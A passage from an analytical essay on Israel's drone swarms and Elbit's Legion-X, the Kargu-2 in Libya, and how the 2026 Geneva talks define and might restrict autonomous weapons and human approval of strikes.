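The strongest official statement came a year later from Yaron Sarig, who heads DDR&D's work on AI and autonomy. He said in the Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025) that Israel had deployed tens of thousands of autonomous systems, "from drone swarms to agile ground robotics". Sarig was in a position to know, but he named no manufacturer, unit or mission, and he was promoting the ministry's work at a technology conference. Breaking Defense's *Israeli official says Gaza conflict was ‘first robotics war’* reports that the talk was specifically about ground robots. Its example of machines working as a group was a set of unmanned armoured carriers opening a route.

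Sarig may also have used "swarm" loosely, as the industry often does. XTEND, an Israeli company whose drones the army has used widely in Gaza, shows how much the label can vary. Its chief executive, Aviv Shapira, described "teams" of three to five drones in an interview for *Teams Of IDF Drones Work Together In Gaza Combat Missions* (Hambling, 2024). Most of the drones hover outside doors and windows and alert the operator if they detect a possible threat, while the operator flies one drone at a time, perhaps around the building and then through its rooms. The New Arab later reported that an XTEND product for the US military was a "multi-dimensional drone swarm" under one operator.

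As Hambling describes it, an XTEND team needs fewer personnel but is not clearly a swarm in the strict sense. The drones share a radio network and can relay one another's signals, but the operator decides where each one goes. Hambling does not describe them dividing up an area or changing position in response to each other.

Many other drones in Gaza had one pilot each. Globes' *Israeli drone startups gain battlefield experience* reported in January 2024 that soldiers flew XTEND drones with goggles and a joystick, and that the army had fitted some with warheads. Israel Hayom (2024) later visited a battalion of the Paratroopers Brigade in Shuja'iyya, in eastern Gaza, where dozens of drones could be heard overhead. The battalion's drone team had started with one observation drone and later began dropping bombs. One soldier had learned to fly drones mostly by watching videos of Ukrainian troops.

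This was the same brigade whose company had flown swarms in 2021. The team's soldiers were evidently improvising with drones they flew by hand, but one team in one battalion is too small a sample to judge how far the army got with its plan for more swarm companies.

In a study for the Modern War Institute, Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed found a similar mixture among Israel's small drones. One reserve brigade had bought more than a hundred commercial drones. The experimental Ghost Unit operated "packs" of reconnaissance and attack drones, the closest thing to a swarm that they describe. They do not say whether those drones coordinated with each other, and they do not mention Legion-X.

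Chávez and Swed quote a commentator who lists Lanius among the drone models spreading through the army. This is some evidence that Israeli troops had Lanius, but not that they used it in a swarm, because a soldier can operate it from a handheld unit without Legion-X.

Elbit's rival Israel Aerospace Industries has been more open about its ground robots. In October 2024 it confirmed that the army had used them in recent operations and released video of unmanned bulldozers and armoured carriers. Lappin wrote in *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system* that the locations shown appeared to be in Gaza.

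Israeli forces probably did use some drones in coordinated groups after October 2023, given Sarig's statement, the army's use of swarms in 2021 and the order for swarm-capable drones. Legion-X could plausibly have controlled some of them, but the public evidence does not establish this. The absence of a publicly named mission is only weak evidence against it, because the army kept the 2021 swarms secret until the fighting ended.

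### The army's planned branch for robots and AI

In September 2026 the IDF's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, announced a new branch for unmanned systems and artificial intelligence. Zamir had signed the 2024 contracts with Elbit when he was director general of the defence ministry. CTech's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare* reported that the branch would open by early December and oversee robotic systems on land, at sea and in the air.

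Zamir said the machines would work beside soldiers "or in independent missions". *Robotics wars* (Swan, 2026) also quotes this phrase. An independent mission here is one without troops alongside. A distant operator could still approve each attack, but Zamir did not say whether one would.

The branch does not seem to have opened yet. Zamir was apparently still speaking of efforts to create it on 2 December (Sky News Arabia, 2026), and no report of an opening had appeared by 5 December. The army is also setting up a robotics brigade, which *Israel unveils new IDF ‘Space Force’ to prepare for warfare beyond Earth* (Ben Kimon, 2026) mentioned in October.

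## What do these cases mean for the debate over autonomous weapons?

If the published accounts are right, the 2021 Gaza swarm was not an autonomous weapon, because people in a command post selected the targets. Legion-X is harder to classify because Elbit sells it in several forms and does not fully explain how the approval step works.

### What a ban would cover

Since 2014, governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has tried to settle which weapons new rules should cover. The December 2025 draft of the group's *Rolling Text* (2025) describes LAWS as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks, even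 if a person sets the parameters of the targets.

The group agreed on a final version in September 2026. According to an automatic UN transcript, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the words "is capable of" applied to the whole description, so a weapon's purpose or main function does not matter. An exception covers a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the people behind the attack have determined. It does not apply if they give the weapon a category of targets and let it select among them.

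| Arrangement | Who selects the target | Would the description cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 swarm | The command post | No |
| Legion-X search kit without weapons | The user or another unit | No |
| Lanius, if the operator approves after seeing the person | The operator | Not if the software makes other attacks impossible |
| Lanius, if the operator approves before a door opens | The drone, within limits the operator set | Probably |
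| Kargu-2 in Libya, as UN experts described it | The drone | Yes |

In the Defense One article, Kallenborn reached the same conclusion about Gaza, writing that a ban on autonomous weapons "would not likely cover the drone swarm Israel used", and treated a ban on small, human-controlled swarms as a separate issue.

For Lanius, much depends on when the operator gives approval. An operator who approves before the door opens has chosen a place and time but not a person. Israel could argue that the people in a particular room are a "specific group", but that argument is weak if the operator does not know who they are.

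A weapon that meets the description would not necessarily be illegal. Many supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricting the others. A Lanius that chose a person to attack would fall under the proposed ban, while a drone that chose only rocket launchers might remain legal with restrictions.

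### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported on fighting there in 2020, when forces of the UN-recognised government pursued retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 had hunted down the troops and their convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

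The panel did not report that a drone had killed people autonomously, though many news outlets read it that way. It listed piloted drones beside the Kargu-2 without saying which had hit what, and it identified no particular autonomous attack or victim. Even if the Kargu-2 could attack without a link to its operator, an operator may have been controlling it at the time. STM's chief executive later denied that the Kargu-2 could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company had an obvious interest in denying this, but wreckage would not show which mode the drone had flown in.

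The Kargu-2 probably reached the battlefield in Libya, but nobody has publicly proved that it attacked autonomously there. Even if it did, it did not need to coordinate with other drones, which would make it the opposite of the Gaza swarm.

### Does approval keep a person in control?

An operator may know something that is missing from the software's data, for instance that a family has just returned to a house, and can refuse the attack. Requiring approval also leaves a person accountable for the attack. These are good reasons to want a person in the loop, but only if that person has enough time and information to question the software's output.

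Suppose drones film 1,000 objects, of which 10 are rocket launchers. The software finds 9 of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 objects, or about 20. The operator receives 29 alerts, about two-thirds of them false. The operator's review is then the main safeguard against mistaken attacks, and at one minute per alert it takes about half an hour. If many alerts arrive together, that review is hard to fit into the few minutes that Defense Update reported between detection and strike in 2021.

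If better software wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other objects, or about one, the operator gets ten alerts and nine are correct. Far fewer mistakes reach the operator, but after a run of correct alerts the operator has less reason to check the next one carefully.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's advice too readily. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. No lives were at stake, so we cannot infer from the experiment how often a soldier would approve a bad strike. Operators in the 2008 drone experiment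 similarly fixated on the computer's suggestions.

The command post in 2021 had other intelligence besides the drones' pictures, which offers some protection as long as both sources don't rely on the same software's judgement. The time available for review also depends on the target, since an underground launchpad will still be there after a second look, but a crew carrying rockets may not. The same company could therefore review one target carefully and approve the next in a hurry.

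The elements that the Geneva experts agreed in September 2026 call for human control and judgement, but governments disagree about what that involves. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia supported human control but wanted each state to decide its form. Turkey put on record that the text did not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

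### A safeguard that software can remove

Once a drone can find a target, track it and fly into it, human approval may be just a condition in its software that allows an attack only if the operator has confirmed it. An engineer could delete that condition without visibly changing the aircraft. Armies have a motive to do so because jamming can cut the drone off from its operator.

Removing the step may be harder than this suggests. A manufacturer could build the fuse to require a new coded message from the operator for every attack. An army would also have to trust the software not to hit its own soldiers, so making the weapon safe enough to use could take years even if deleting the condition took only minutes.

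Outsiders would struggle to check either way. A demonstration with the approval step switched on reveals little about what happens when it is off. Inspectors could learn more from the source code and the records of past attacks, but they would also have to confirm that the same version of the software ran in the field. Few governments are likely to allow such inspections. Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu-2, said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

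Supporters of a treaty can reply that arms control does not always need inspectors, since the Biological Weapons Convention has banned an entire class of weapons since 1975 without an inspection system. But the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining, so the convention's history also supports the sceptics' case. A ban on autonomous weapons could still influence what law-abiding armies buy and how they train, but other countries might discover a violation only years later.

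The experts' phrase "is capable of" makes this problem more important. If a weapon counts whenever a change of setting could enable autonomous attack, the rules might cover many armed drones that armies use only with approval. If only the current setting counts, an army could keep its drones outside the rules in peacetime and change the setting in war. In den Bosch's explanation does not settle which reading is right.

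### Better information and more strikes

Three duties under the laws of war matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

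A rocket launcher is a military objective even in a school yard, but the attacker still has other duties. Drones watching the yard could help the attacker fulfill them all by confirming that the object is a launcher, showing how many people are nearby, and letting the army wait until they leave. Russia made a broader version of this argument at the September meeting, where it said that the advantages of autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm.

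The same drones could also lead to more attacks. If an army makes 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, 40 civilians die. If better information halves that average but the drones find enough targets for 300 strikes, 60 die. Each strike might still be proportionate, because the law compares civilian harm with military advantage for each attack and sets no limit on the total harm in a campaign.

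An army could answer that the extra strikes destroy more launchers, which protects civilians on its own side and might shorten the war. Whether this outweighs the additional deaths depends on how many rocket launches each strike prevents, and nobody has published those figures for the 2021 swarm.

Distinction is harder when the target is a person. A launcher has a recognisable shape, but whether someone is a lawful target can depend on their behaviour. For example, soldiers may not attack a fighter who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Kallenborn warns that changing a single pixel can make image-recognition software classify a stealth bomber as a dog. The example shows that software can fail in ways a human observer would not expect, but it doesn't give an error rate for drones in combat, because researchers have produced such errors by deliberately altering pictures.

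### Kallenborn's proposals

Kallenborn doubts that the great powers will accept a broad ban on autonomous weapons and proposes narrower limits on high-risk types such as swarms that attack people. Powerful states might agree to these limits if such swarms were more of a threat than a help to them.

That limit would probably not cover the 2021 swarm either, since it searched for launchers. It might cover a group of Lanius drones that hunted people inside a building. The limit would be hard to enforce because an army could use the same drones against a launcher one day and its crew the next.

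Kallenborn suggests keeping swarms away from terrorists by extending UN Security Council Resolution 1540 or adopting similar measures. The resolution requires states to stop terrorist groups acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Police would look for large drone purchases and for extremists modifying control systems. Kallenborn also wants states to share defences against swarms with partners at risk.

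Kallenborn cites Perdix, a small drone that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed, as evidence that the technology could spread. In 2016 the US military released 103 of them from three fighter jets. But few groups have the engineering skill of MIT students, and the military supplied the jets. Terrorists may not need swarm software, though, if they can launch many drones on preloaded routes. Controlling purchases would also be difficult because farmers and film crews buy much of the same equipment.

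Kallenborn's most disputed claim is that large swarms create risks similar to those of weapons of mass destruction. No person could plausibly exercise meaningful control over 1,000 drones, let alone a million, and mistakes could kill civilians or escalate a conflict.

The comparison with nuclear weapons looks exaggerated in terms of explosive power. Lanius carries 150 grams of explosive, so 1,000 of them would carry 150 kilograms, less than one 2,000-pound aircraft bomb contains. But each drone could attack a different person. With the 0.25 chance of success that Sean Williams assumed in the *Swarm Weapons* simulation, 1,000 drones would hit about 250 people. That would be a massacre, though a nuclear weapon can do far more harm to a city. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a swarm could in principle spare civilians standing beside its targets.

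The comparison is more convincing as a warning about human control, because a commander who launches a million armed drones cannot review their targets one by one. The systems used in Gaza and described in Elbit's brochures are far smaller.

### The talks in Geneva

The expert group held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes the weapons and covers existing law, human control, ways to reduce risks, and accountability, but it creates no new legal obligations. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result", while Austria, which wants a treaty, complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

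The CCW's 128 member states then met in Geneva for a review conference from 16 to 21 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Around 100 countries supported binding rules. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report on the outcome that The Jerusalem Post published.

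*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an article that openly favours a treaty, gives the fullest account of the bargaining. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. In the early hours of Saturday, delegates were considering a weaker proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

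States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Løvold considers this a failure because it leaves Russia and the United States with a veto. A diplomat quoted by Reuters was more hopeful, because a protocol remained possible and the mandate was short. Løvold's pessimism seems better founded, because any government can still block the result, even though the two-year deadline puts some pressure on them all.

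The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and support there for resolutions on autonomous weapons has been consistently high. The Assembly adopted Resolution 79/62 in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). In November 2025 its disarmament committee backed a resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* puts the number in favour in October 2026 at 163. These resolutions do not bind states, and voting for one does not necessarily mean supporting a treaty. The 2025 text only asked the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation".

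### Israel's position

Israel abstained when the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee first voted on autonomous weapons in November 2023, as *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reported. Over the years, its delegates in Geneva have argued that existing law is sufficient, that autonomous weapons might help armies comply with it, and that people exercise judgement throughout a weapon's life, including when they design and program it.

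If human judgement when a weapon is programmed can be enough, the law need not require a person to approve each strike. Elbit's promise of human approval is therefore stricter than the rule Israel appears to want. An Israeli commander who dropped the approval step would not necessarily break the laws of war, but would still have to obey them.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Israel has joined neither of those treaties and probably wouldn't join this one, but the new treaty could still affect Elbit, which sells drones abroad. A customer bound by the treaty might insist on a version of Legion-X that cannot attack without approval, which would give Elbit a commercial reason to show how the approval step works.
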